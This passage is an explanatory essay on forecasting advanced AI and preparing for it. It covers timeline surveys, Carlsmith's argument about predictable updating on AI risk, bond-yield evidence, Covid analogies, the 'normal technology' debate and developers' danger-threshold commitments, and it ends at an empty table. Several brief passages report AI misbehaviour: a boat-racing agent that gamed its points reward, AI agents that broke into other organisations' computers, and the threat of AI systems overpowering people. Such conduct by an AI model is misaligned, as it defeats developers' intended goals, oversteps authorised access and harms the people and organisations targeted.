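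A hospital or a ministry could not work out what to expect from a time horizon alone, even a precise one. Most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that a computer can score, while much office work has neither. People who accept the same measurements also disagree about what will follow from them. In METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters predicted how much progress would accelerate, and how society would change, if AI systems achieved various hypothetical results. Eighteen people are too few to settle the question, but asking about effects separately from dates helps show what people disagree about.

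### The spread of dates in 2026

Forecasters give very different dates for advanced AI partly because they are forecasting different things.

One of the earlier forecasts comes from Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who estimated the chance that an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement, The Decoder reported in May 2026. The AI Futures Project forecasts an "Automated Coder", a system so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

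Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from many people, has two well-known questions about general AI. The harder one requires a single system to pass a demanding conversation test, score well on tests of knowledge, and control a robot to assemble a complicated model car. The easier one leaves out the robot but includes learning to play an old video game.

The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which forecast when a system will outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the survey, from April and May 2026.

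| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI builds its successor unaided | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | October 2032 |
| Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | Better than top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
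| Institute's experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The last two dates assume that the milestone arrives this century, and the panel's median forecast for the chance of that is 80 percent. The overall median is therefore later than the table suggests, because a 50 percent overall chance requires a 62.5 percent chance (0.5/0.8) under that assumption.

The panel also predicts whether most of its members will agree that the milestone has arrived, which is not quite the same as predicting its arrival. Questions worded this way are easy to misreport. In *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its description of an earlier question about how panelists would judge AI's progress.

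Definitions do not explain all the disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and about half to differences between experts. A minister who consults a single expert will therefore see only about half of the variation, even if that expert is frank about being unsure. Most of the panel's forecasts also fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about.

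Forecasters have moved their dates earlier as AI systems have improved. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites surveys of machine-learning researchers that gave median dates of 2061 and 2059 for AI that outperforms people at every task. A survey in late 2023 by Katja Grace and colleagues put the date at 2047, more than a decade earlier than a similar survey had the year before. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates had influenced many people in the field, moved her own median from 2050 to 2040. These revisions raise the question of why seeing AI improve changed researchers' minds so much if they had already expected it to improve.

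### Expecting to be more worried later

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observed that many people became much more worried about AI after trying GPT-4. This made sense for anyone who had not expected such a capable system so soon. But Carlsmith had expected language models to improve quickly, and some part of him was still surprised when he used one. He argued that people who expect a capable system to arrive, and expect to be more worried when it does, should be more worried now.

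The argument rests on a rule of probability. A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, with each weighted by how likely they are to end up holding it:

p(today) = Σ P(evidence) × p(after seeing that evidence)

Carlsmith applied this to the risk of "doom", a catastrophe in which AI systems with the wrong goals kill people or permanently take power from them. In his example, someone thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". They would put the risk of doom at 50 percent if GPT-6 is scary smart and at 10 percent if it isn't. Their estimate of the risk today should therefore be 42 percent (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10). If they say 10 percent, they are either underestimating how they will react to GPT-6 or ignoring a reaction they already expect.

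The rule allows people to expect their estimate to move in a particular direction. The person at 42 percent has an 80 percent chance of rising to 50 and a 20 percent chance of falling to 10, which average out to 42. Carlsmith gives another example, from Grace, of people in a boat on a river. They think there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10 percent chance that any waterfall will be big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8 percent. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign one mile downstream. They will probably find no sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10 percent, even though they still expect to survive.

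But the rule does limit how large an increase people can expect. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10 percent today and has a chance c of ever reaching 80 percent. In the cases where they reach it, the catastrophe is at least 80 percent likely, so those cases alone contribute 0.8c to today's probability. This cannot exceed the whole 10 percent:

0.8c ≤ 0.10, so c ≤ 12.5%

In the same way, nobody should think there is more than a 50 percent chance that their probability will ever double. Someone who puts the risk at one in five million, a figure Carlsmith takes from the philosopher David Thorstad, should see at most a one in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1 percent. The limit also applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone at 99.99 percent should see at most a 1 percent chance of ever falling to 99 percent.

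Carlsmith found that he had broken the rule himself. In 2021 he had estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent, and the chance that people would build the dangerous kind of system by then at 65 percent. Together, these estimates implied that he would put the risk below 8 percent if such systems existed. He realised he would be far more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his 5 percent estimate.

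Forecasts on Metaculus offer a rough check on whether forecasters update predictably. If Metaculus users had consistently underestimated how good new models would be, nearly every important release should have moved their forecast date for general AI earlier. The economists Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at 30 model release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 of them and later around 13, a split that chance could easily produce. This count ignores the size of each change, and Metaculus users are unusually practised at forecasting, whereas most people have never written down a probability that anyone could check.

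### The case for trusting a sceptical gut

Carlsmith used to give his gut feeling more weight. For years he found the arguments about AI risk convincing but did not feel afraid, and he took this as a sign that the arguments might be missing something. He still thinks this can be sensible. People know things they cannot put into words, and someone who urges them to ignore their instincts may be getting around a useful defence. The long record of false alarms in other fields is another reason for caution when an argument predicts something that has never happened.

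Fear felt when an event is near can also be a poor guide to how likely it is. Someone afraid of flying may know that he will think a crash quite likely once he is on board, but he should not adopt that estimate at home. Adopting the view you expect to hold later makes sense only if that view will be a sensible response to evidence. Carlsmith accepts this and says that deciding whether it will be is a judgement call. He trusts his later self more because he will have seen the AI systems by then, and says he would trust that self just as much if it turned out to be less afraid.

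So the rule can show that a person's beliefs are inconsistent without showing which one to change. Someone whose estimate is 10 percent today, but who expects it to jump to 50, could raise today's estimate or decide in advance to distrust the later one. They should have a reason for that distrust, such as the passenger's knowledge of how rarely planes crash, but there is no comparable track record for advanced AI.

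Thorstad's doubts go deeper, because he is not convinced that anyone can usefully estimate the risk. The arithmetic hardly constrains someone who has no definite probability. Carlsmith partly agrees, warning that human reasoning about tiny probabilities is fragile and that nobody's beliefs follow the formula exactly. His own level of worry varies from day to day. By the rule, someone whose estimate moves between 20 and 30 percent should see at most about a half-percent chance of it rising and falling back ten times in a row, yet many people's moods swing more often than that. Grace suggests that people can hold only some of the evidence in mind at once, so different parts of it influence them most on different days.

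Feeling the danger can also do harm. In *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a student describes coming to feel what he already believed about AI and his own mortality. This led him to examine the arguments more closely, but he also became depressed, lost motivation and thought less clearly. He stresses that he had other difficulties and that his experience may not be typical. He advises people who can act on a belief without feeling it not to try to feel it. Carlsmith replied that how to live with a belief is a separate question from whether it is true.

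People can believe a forecast and still not prepare for it. A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that people who felt they had anticipated AI progress earlier than others had rarely worked out what to do differently. But waiting for the forecast event before acting can be expensive, as it was for banks that still held long-term bonds when interest rates began to rise in 2022.

### What interest rates should do if advanced AI is near

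Investors have money at stake, so market prices might reveal their beliefs more reliably than a survey. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should be high if investors expect transformative AI soon. They defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They later published an academic version, in which they counted AI as transformative if it raised world economic growth above 30 percent a year or caused human extinction.

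Their argument starts from a standard equation:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of the economy, σ measures how much people want to keep their spending steady over time, and ρ measures how much they prefer money now to money later, partly because they might die first. People who expect to be either much richer or dead in ten years have little reason to save today, so they save less and borrow more, which raises interest rates. If σ is 1 and ρ is 1 percent, raising growth from 2 to 30 percent a year raises the real rate from 3 to 31 percent.

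Investors would demand higher real interest rates even if they were unsure how advanced AI would affect them. Suppose the real rate would otherwise be 3 percent, and they see a 20 percent chance that within ten years AI will have made them either immensely rich or dead, so that money is nearly worthless to them. A ten-year bond is then worth only 80 percent as much to them, and at that price it yields about 5.3 percent a year (1.03/0.8^(1/10) − 1). If the chance were 50 percent, it would yield about 10.4 percent.

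Actual rates were much lower. The American 30-year real rate was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, and the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4 percent in autumn 2021. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. If markets were wrong, they thought, investors could earn at least $1 trillion in American government bonds alone.

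There is some evidence that people behave as the equation predicts. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high real interest rates tended to come before faster growth. But the data cover only a few decades, and both were falling for much of that time, which could produce the same pattern. The evidence on mortality comes from individuals. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened people's lives, they saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

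### Why informed investors might not bet

A critic of the argument replied that an investor who expected transformative AI would have little reason to bet on it. For example, if a machine will pay $100 on the day after transformative AI arrives, but money is worthless by then, nobody will want to own the machine on the last day, so nobody will pay for it the day before, or the day before that. An investor who bets that interest rates will rise has a similar problem, because the bet pays in time only if other people come to share the belief while money still matters.

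Such an investor could instead save less and spend more, but one person's spending hardly affects world interest rates. The critic estimated that tens of millions of people would have to change how much they save for rates to move. On this view, interest rates reflect the expectations of prosperous American and European households more than those of the best-informed investors.

Others pointed out that money might still be useful after powerful AI arrives. Property rights might survive, and someone with a trillion dollars might still want to be richer than a neighbour who has the same amount. That makes the bet more attractive, but it weakens the original argument that people will stop saving because more money will do them little good. Investors who expect powerful AI also have easier ways to profit, and many have made money from shares in chipmakers and AI companies. One participant in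 the discussion, who had spoken to many investors, said that most of them did not expect explosive progress soon. If so, low interest rates did reflect what investors believed, but asking investors was a more direct way to learn this.

Investors have also forecast interest rates poorly. They badly underestimated the rises of 2022, so their view of the next 30 years deserves modest weight.

### Bond yields when new models appear

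Later theory has made it less clear which way interest rates should move. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises the objection that the effect depends on what growth provides. If growth brought only more of today's goods, an extra dollar would matter less in the future, so people would have less reason to save. But if AI led to a treatment that added ten healthy years to a person's life, people might save more to afford it.

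Two papers by the economist Caleb Maresca show that the predicted effect of transformative AI on interest rates depends heavily on the assumptions. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households whose share of AI labour after the transition can depend on their wealth beforehand, and finds that interest rates rise well before transformative AI arrives. A newer paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), allows for differences between households. In its model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year, but the interest rate on safe assets falls close to zero, and investors demand an extra return of more than 20 percent for holding shares.

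Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term US government bond yields fell when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released important models. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus users expected general AI sooner. According to the simple equation, yields should have risen if investors had become more confident of rapid growth or more afraid of extinction.

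Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the actual release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years, correcting for having tested many bonds. In the 15 trading days on either side of a release, changes as large as the real ones would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. With 30 days on either side, the figure was 13 percent. A second method, which shifted the bond data backwards and forwards in time, gave 8 and 15 percent. These results are moderate evidence of a connection between the releases and bond yields.

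The falls are harder to interpret. In the simplest model, the average release lowered either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the reduction in expected growth would total about 1.5 points, most of the growth that a rich country normally expects. This is hard to believe unless news on other days pushed expectations back up.

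Investors might instead have expected AI to enrich people who own shares, leaving others with more reason to hold safe bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a newsletter post by Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author, offers another explanation, that good news about AI improves the government's finances and makes its debt safer. Under either explanation, yields could fall while investors became more optimistic about AI.

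The result also depends on which releases are counted. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) adds open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and finds that yields rose around their release. For open and closed models together, the total effect is hard to distinguish from zero.

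## Where the comparison between AI and past shocks holds and where it fails

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna used the Covid-19 pandemic to judge how well governments would cope if AI improved gradually. Her comparison is about how institutions respond to warnings, and much of it holds up. In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, used the pandemic to warn office workers that their jobs were about to change. AI and a virus differ a good deal here, since his comparison is about how fast a shock spreads and whom it reaches.

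### What gradual progress is supposed to offer

Krakovna uses a definition from another researcher, Paul Christiano, under which progress is gradual if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even gradual progress in this sense would be extremely fast. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19), whereas the world economy now grows by about 3 percent a year, a rate at which doubling takes more than 20 years.

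The forum post *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* argues that gradual AI progress is more likely to end well than sudden progress, though not safer in every respect. The usual reason for considering it safer is that society would live with weaker AI systems before it faced dangerous ones. Krakovna named three advantages that gradual progress should bring: people could learn from experience, act on warning signs, and agree in time that there was a serious problem. She argued that governments had all three advantages with Covid-19 and made little use of them.

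Governments had experience of SARS, but its lessons applied poorly to Covid-19, which spread through people without symptoms. The most capable AI systems may likewise differ from weaker ones in ways that make the usual safeguards fail. Western governments had at least a month's warning as the virus spread in China, but most neither stocked up on protective equipment nor expanded testing. Agreement that the threat was serious came late. People were still calling the disease "just like the flu" in March 2020, and anyone who acted earlier risked looking foolish. Krakovna expects the same with AI, where people who dismiss the danger often pass for prudent sceptics.

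Krakovna returned to the comparison after the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021. Britain had delayed its lockdown against the earlier Alpha variant to avoid cancelling Christmas, and several countries had banned travel to keep Omicron out when it was already spreading there. Nobody had seriously moved to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, although a laboratory accident might have started the pandemic. (The American government ordered a pause in its funding of such research in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak.) But Krakovna also thought that governments had reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, and she took this as a sign that institutions can improve with practice, at least when the new warning resembles the old ones.

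Some governments, including those of Taiwan and New Zealand, handled COVID-19 well from the start. Their success is less reassuring for AI, because a careful country could keep the virus out but may not be able to protect itself from an AI system that a careless company builds elsewhere.

### Replies to Krakovna

Another AI safety researcher gave several reasons to expect institutions to handle AI better than they handled Covid-19. The pandemic created unfamiliar problems. In earlier epidemics, a country short of masks could buy them from places the disease had not reached, but in 2020 everyone wanted them at once. With AI, the researcher expected the causes of dangerous behaviour to stay much the same as systems became more powerful, so solutions found on weak systems would still work on strong ones. Governments took about two months to act in 2020, which was too slow for a virus but quick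 compared with the years that gradual AI progress would allow. Developers can also prevent harm by not releasing a dangerous system, while a government facing a new virus can only limit the damage.

Critics answered that governments had failed at familiar problems too. American regulators had held up testing, for example, and many countries had put off lockdowns for weeks after simple arithmetic showed they were needed. The researcher accepted that the unfamiliarity of the problems could not explain away the failures of 2020. Krakovna added that people can prevent some pandemics by reducing contact with wild animals and making laboratories more secure.

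Having years to act is also less of an advantage than it seems. British officials had more than three years between Exercise Cygnus and Covid-19 and still had not finished implementing most of the exercise's lessons. The researcher partly recognised this problem, noting that AI might never produce a crisis that forces quick decisions. The argument about prevention is stronger, but it depends on developers recognising a dangerous system and choosing not to release it.

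Another critic thought the pandemic was more like a sudden leap in AI, because the virus appeared suddenly. Gradually improving AI, in this view, would be as obvious as cars are. Krakovna replied that people could see AI everywhere and still not worry. Someone with a harmless robot at home might conclude that fears about more powerful systems were overblown. The mild swine flu pandemic of 2009 seems to have reassured British governments in a similar way.

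### February 2020 and February 2026

In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) asked readers to think back to February 2020, when stockpiling seemed eccentric and the world was about three weeks from changing completely. He wrote that AI could already do the technical part of his job. He would describe an app, leave his computer for four hours and come back to finished work. He said programmers had felt this first and that lawyers, accountants, doctors and analysts would follow, probably within five years. He advised readers to pay for the best AI models, practise with them for an hour a day, build up savings, and be careful about debts they could repay only if their current income lasted.

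*Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Shumer's essay had more than 55 million views on X within about a day. A view does not mean that someone read all 5,000 words. Kahn had predicted in a book that AI would transform office work by 2029, but he thought Shumer was wrong to expect other professions to follow programming so quickly.

Pavón's *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* argues that AI does not spread the way Covid-19 did. A virus spreads by contagion, whether or not anyone wants it, but AI reaches a workplace only after someone has bought it, checked that it is legal, settled who is liable for its mistakes and persuaded the staff to use it. Pavón exaggerates when he calls Covid-19 indifferent to human institutions, since death rates in 2020 differed enormously between countries with different policies. But he is right that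 employers have to choose to adopt AI. Shumer accepted that compliance, liability and inertia would slow adoption in some industries, so the two men disagree mainly about how long the delay will last.

Kahn argues that AI came to programming first because a computer can run a program and test whether it works, so developers can train AI systems on millions of automatically marked attempts. No similar test exists for a legal strategy or a treatment plan. Kahn cites GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI systems on professional tasks, in which human experts agreed with one another's judgements only 71 percent of the time and the automatic marker agreed with them only 66 percent of the time. His inference that a company relying on automatic checks might get a wrong answer in a third of cases goes too far, because much of the disagreement among the experts must be a matter of taste, and the automatic marker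 did only five percentage points worse than they did. But the figures do show that many professions lack a reliable way to check AI's work. Better models have appeared since Kahn wrote, but they don't by themselves give a law firm such a check.

The venture podcast host Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, objected that infections follow a logistic curve, which starts out exponential and levels off as the virus runs out of people to infect. In the simplest version, the growth rate at any moment is:

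r × (1 − N/K)

Here r is the initial growth rate, N is the number of people infected so far, and K is the ceiling, the number who will eventually catch the disease. When 1 percent of those people have caught it, the growth rate is still 99 percent of r, so the ceiling does almost nothing to reduce the pressure on a hospital in the first weeks. Nobody knows where the ceiling for AI is.

Coogan's other objection matters more. Anyone could catch Covid-19, so it made sense to warn everybody at once, but AI will affect some jobs long before others. Surgeons, for example, are less exposed because patients still want a human to operate. General warnings are therefore less useful for AI, but institutions can prepare more easily because they can start with the people and tasks most exposed.

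Weeks, in *Fact checking AI claims*, calls the analogy fundamentally wrong and points to economic data. Normal growth and employment figures are good evidence against the claim that AI has already put large numbers of people out of work. They are weaker evidence about what will happen next, because most countries' figures also looked normal in February 2020.

Someone who is unsure of a forecast should start with precautions that require little sacrifice. An hour a day of practice is one, though Pavón thought it laughably little if Shumer's predictions were true. Shumer's advice to save money is sensible even for readers who think he is probably wrong, because savings help a person who loses a job for any reason.

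### A shock that companies produce on purpose

Unlike Covid-19 or a rise in interest rates, advanced AI is a product that companies build to sell, even as their own leaders warn about it. The speed of progress is therefore partly a choice. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists ways to slow it down, including agreements among researchers to halt some kinds of work until they can be confident that it is safe.

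The people who know most about coming AI systems can also delay them, test them and tell others what to expect, which should make preparation easier. The ozone treaty worked partly because only a small number of companies made the chemicals it restricted. But no AI company controls the pace alone. If five leading developers agreed to wait, and each independently had a 90 percent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all five would do so would be 59 percent (0.9⁵). Each would also have more reason to break the agreement if it suspected that another would.

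The companies' double role also makes their warnings harder to believe. Pavón points out that Shumer's company becomes more valuable when people think AI is urgent, which doesn't make him wrong but gives readers a reason for caution. DuPont's position on ozone was simpler because it sold the chemicals and disputed the danger. When an AI company warns that its product may be dangerously powerful, it also advertises the product, so listeners have to judge how much of the statement is warning and how much is promotion.

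Unlike a pandemic, AI also promises large gains. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing*, give examples such as a hospital system that uses AI to pick out urgent cases from thousands of patients' messages. They complain that comparing AI with a disease frightens people, who then press legislators to restrict it. They favour wide adoption, and their institute campaigns for it, but they are right that the comparison leaves out AI's benefits. Postponing AI by a year also postpones those benefits, whereas the only drawback of postponing a pandemic is the burden of the measures used to do it.

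Suppose, using invented figures, that delaying AI by a year would forgo $1 trillion in benefits and that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. The delay would then be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone would put the loss far higher and accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. Real estimates of both figures would vary enormously, so people who agree about the technology can still disagree about whether to slow it down.

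The prospect of gains therefore makes it harder to win support for delay, but it makes some other preparations easier. A company that profits from AI has money for safeguards, and a hospital that learns to use AI well also learns where the AI fails.

### No earlier case, and no agreed direction

A bank treasurer in 2021 could calculate the damage from higher interest rates with a formula, and flu planners could start from the deaths in the 1918 and 1968 pandemics. People planning for advanced AI have no earlier case from which to estimate its effects.

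Analysts of American mortgages partly made up for a similar gap by comparing towns with different house-price growth. Shumer makes the same kind of comparison when he uses programmers' experience to predict what will happen to lawyers. Kahn objects that the two professions differ in the feature that let AI advance so fast. Later events showed that the comparison between towns had worked, but no such check is available yet for AI.

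The lack of a precedent for advanced AI makes preparation harder in most ways, particularly for anyone deciding how much money to set aside. Its one small advantage is that people are less likely to trust an existing plan too much, as British officials did with their plan for influenza.

Experts also disagree about the direction of AI's effects, though almost everyone expects the systems to become more capable. Shumer cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI will eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Critics reply that earlier technologies created more jobs than they destroyed. Computer security specialists disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Advanced AI therefore only partly fits the description of a foreseeable but hard-to-grasp shock.

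Perhaps the most serious difference from the interest-rate shock is that it is less clear which outcome to prepare for. A treasurer who expects rates to rise knows which bonds to sell. A government might expand benefits and retraining if it expects mass unemployment, or do the opposite if it expects a shortage of skilled workers, and it could waste a great deal of money if it is wrong. Measures that help in both cases, such as collecting better data on which tasks employers hand over to AI, are safer but less effective than measures designed for the outcome that occurs.

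### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will arrive as a shock. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they use "normal" to compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades.

A review in the online legal journal Jotwell uses law firms to illustrate three stages of technological change. A more capable language model is an invention. A legal research tool that uses the model is an innovation. Getting most law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion, which is usually the slowest stage. Electricity did little for factories' productivity for decades, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades."

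Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against judging AI by its test results. *Lab vs. Life*, which examines their argument in detail, quotes the example of GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam. The exam mostly rewards memorisation, which language models are good at, and is weak evidence of whether they can practise law. Hinton's failed forecast about radiologists fits this account well.

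The two researchers apply the same caution to evidence for their own view. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 moved people towards that view, since one product is weak evidence about a change that takes decades. By the same reasoning, the impressive models that prompted Shumer's essay should not have changed anyone's mind very much.

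Kapoor and Narayanan base their policy on a different argument, which they make in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They are replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of jobs but not their view of safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) concludes that AI is not normal, partly because new models develop dangerous abilities that even their developers did not expect. He thinks this could justify stopping companies from selling some products.

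Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, to restricting access to AI. Governments could restrict nuclear weapons because making them requires enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck, since the main techniques are public and competitors can match the leading systems within months. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to control more and more research and software, and a single cheaper training method could still make those controls ineffective. They argue that if restrictions delay the spread by only a few months, the urgent task is to strengthen whatever attackers might target.

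Computer security is their main example. For years, free programs have found software flaws far faster than any person could. Attackers could use these programs, but defenders also used them routinely and had better access to the systems they were testing. In biology, someone planning an attack needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so a government can screen orders for synthetic DNA without restricting AI. These measures also work against attackers who do not use AI, which makes them worthwhile when nobody knows what the danger will be.

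They admit that such transitions can be rough, recalling a time when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping websites. They also admit that governments have invested little in resilience. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by decree. This is awkward for their position, because the policy they recommend depends on the kind of patient administrative work that failed in Britain before Covid-19.

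Slow diffusion also protects people less against attacks than against job losses. The two researchers themselves say in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. A criminal can try a new model on the day it becomes available, while a hospital may take years to buy, approve and install the defences, and slower adoption lengthens that gap.

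*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 forum post, objects more broadly that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but that would not mean they will stay gradual or that AI resembles earlier technologies. Electric motors did not help to design better motors or advise factory owners on how to install them. AI systems already do some of both, so they could shorten the delays on which Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends. How much they will shorten them is unknown, since an AI system cannot easily change a liability law or make a cautious manager trust it. The post suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may still be right, because strong defences matter more if AI is not a normal technology.

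### Failures that allow no second attempt

Resilience means recovering from harm, so it cannot deal with a harm from which nobody recovers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make this objection in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers can test an AI system's safeguards while it is too weak to overpower people, but that the safeguards must still work once it is strong enough to do so. If the safeguards fail at that point, nobody will be left to correct them. The book compares the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs.

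Even if AI disasters are rarely irreversible, the risk accumulates over repeated accidents. Suppose society would have to live through 20 serious AI accidents to learn how to control the technology, and each has a 5 percent chance of being irreversible. The chance that none is irreversible is about 36 percent (0.95²⁰). Lowering the risk per accident to 1 percent raises that chance to about 82 percent. These figures are hypothetical and have no evidence behind them, but they show that society can safely learn by trial and error only if almost every error is recoverable.

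Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the premise. They expect people to stay in control of AI through familiar methods such as limiting a system's access, monitoring it and building in ways to shut it down. They also object to government restrictions based on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, and want a stronger justification for them. This is reasonable when a mistake can be corrected later, but proof of an irreversible harm could arrive only with the harm itself. A government therefore has to act on argument and on experiments with weaker systems, or not act at all.

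The objection shows that resilience alone is not enough for someone who takes an irreversible failure seriously. It does not show that resilience is the wrong policy, since hospitals can prepare to survive cyberattacks while developers are also required to pass tests before releasing a system. The disagreement depends on how likely an irreversible failure is, which we cannot learn from past shocks.

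### Whether early accidents bring reform

People who are hopeful about gradual progress often expect small accidents to bring reform before a large one. Texas passed a law after the 2021 freeze, and South Korea made reforms after MERS. The quicker response to Omicron also supports this expectation. AI developers can also react faster than a legislature. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers.

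Other accidents changed little, including the earlier Texas freezes and, in the long run, the SARS outbreak in Ontario. One participant in the debate about Krakovna's comparison argued that regulators tend to use whatever tool they already have, whether or not it suits the new problem. Another answered that institutions adopt bad policies but also notice and correct them, and doubted that experts working full time on AI would be so careless.

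Part of the disagreement is about what counts as learning from an accident. In 2016 OpenAI trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The boat went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A programmer could draw the narrow lesson that this game needs a different scoring rule. The broad lesson is that AI systems may pursue the goal their developers specified instead of the one the developers intended. People who draw the broad lesson may foresee a failure they have never seen, while those who draw only narrow lessons will meet each new danger unprepared. But a broad lesson is harder to turn into a rule that an inspector can enforce.

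Reform also takes time, and AI may keep changing in the meantime. Mandatory federal standards for cold weather began taking effect only about two years after the 2021 freeze. They could still work because power plants had changed little by then. But if the time horizon of AI systems doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years (2⁶). Rules that took two years to write after an AI accident would cover the systems that caused it but might miss the ones in use by then.

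Reform comes more quickly when someone has already drafted it. In 1962 Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly in other countries, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years investigating the drug industry, and a weakened version of his bill was struggling in Congress. Within about three months of the news, Congress passed a stronger version requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. American regulators had already kept thalidomide off the market because they doubted its safety, so the law's best-known requirement, which was ready before the news broke, did not address the failure that had caused the outcry.

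## Promises by AI developers to act at set danger levels

An advance trigger is a commitment to take a stated action once a stated sign appears. Senator Kefauver's drug bill was ready when the thalidomide news broke, but it had no such trigger because nobody had promised to pass it. In 1976, for example, American officials could have stored the swine flu vaccine and agreed to start injections only if the virus appeared outside Fort Dix. DuPont's promise in 1975 to stop making CFCs if they proved harmful was a poor trigger, because the company never said what evidence would count as proof.

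Anthropic published the first policy for acting when AI models reach set danger levels in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research institute GovAI. The developers name abilities that would make a model dangerous, test new models for them, and state which safeguards a model with those abilities would need. In 2026 some models came close to these danger levels, and one reached the highest level its developer had set for cyberattacks.

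### Why a promise is easier to make early

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its next model will need months of extra safety work, and that the delay would cost it $2 billion. If it promises now to delay in that case, the expected cost is $400 million, and nobody has a launch date or a bonus at stake yet. If tests later show that the model needs the work, keeping the promise will cost the full $2 billion.

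A developer that looks only at its own interests will keep the promise if:

B + F > C

A developer will keep a promise to delay a model if the delay costs less than the sum of what the developer gains from the lower risk and what it would lose by breaking its word, such as fines or customers' trust. Suppose, with invented figures, that the delay costs $2 billion, the gain is $1.5 billion and the loss from breaking its word would be $1 billion. The developer then keeps the promise. A close rival raises the cost of delay, because customers can go elsewhere, and lowers the gain, because the rival's model may do the same harm anyway. If the cost were $3 billion and the gain $0.5 billion, the developer would keep its promise only if breaking it would lose more than $2.5 billion. A company that can rewrite its own policy at any time probably has little to lose by breaking its word.

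### From a threshold to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. In May 2026 the company called it the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The framework deals only with severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Each danger has two thresholds, High and Critical.

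| Danger and level | Sign | Promised action |
|---|---|---|
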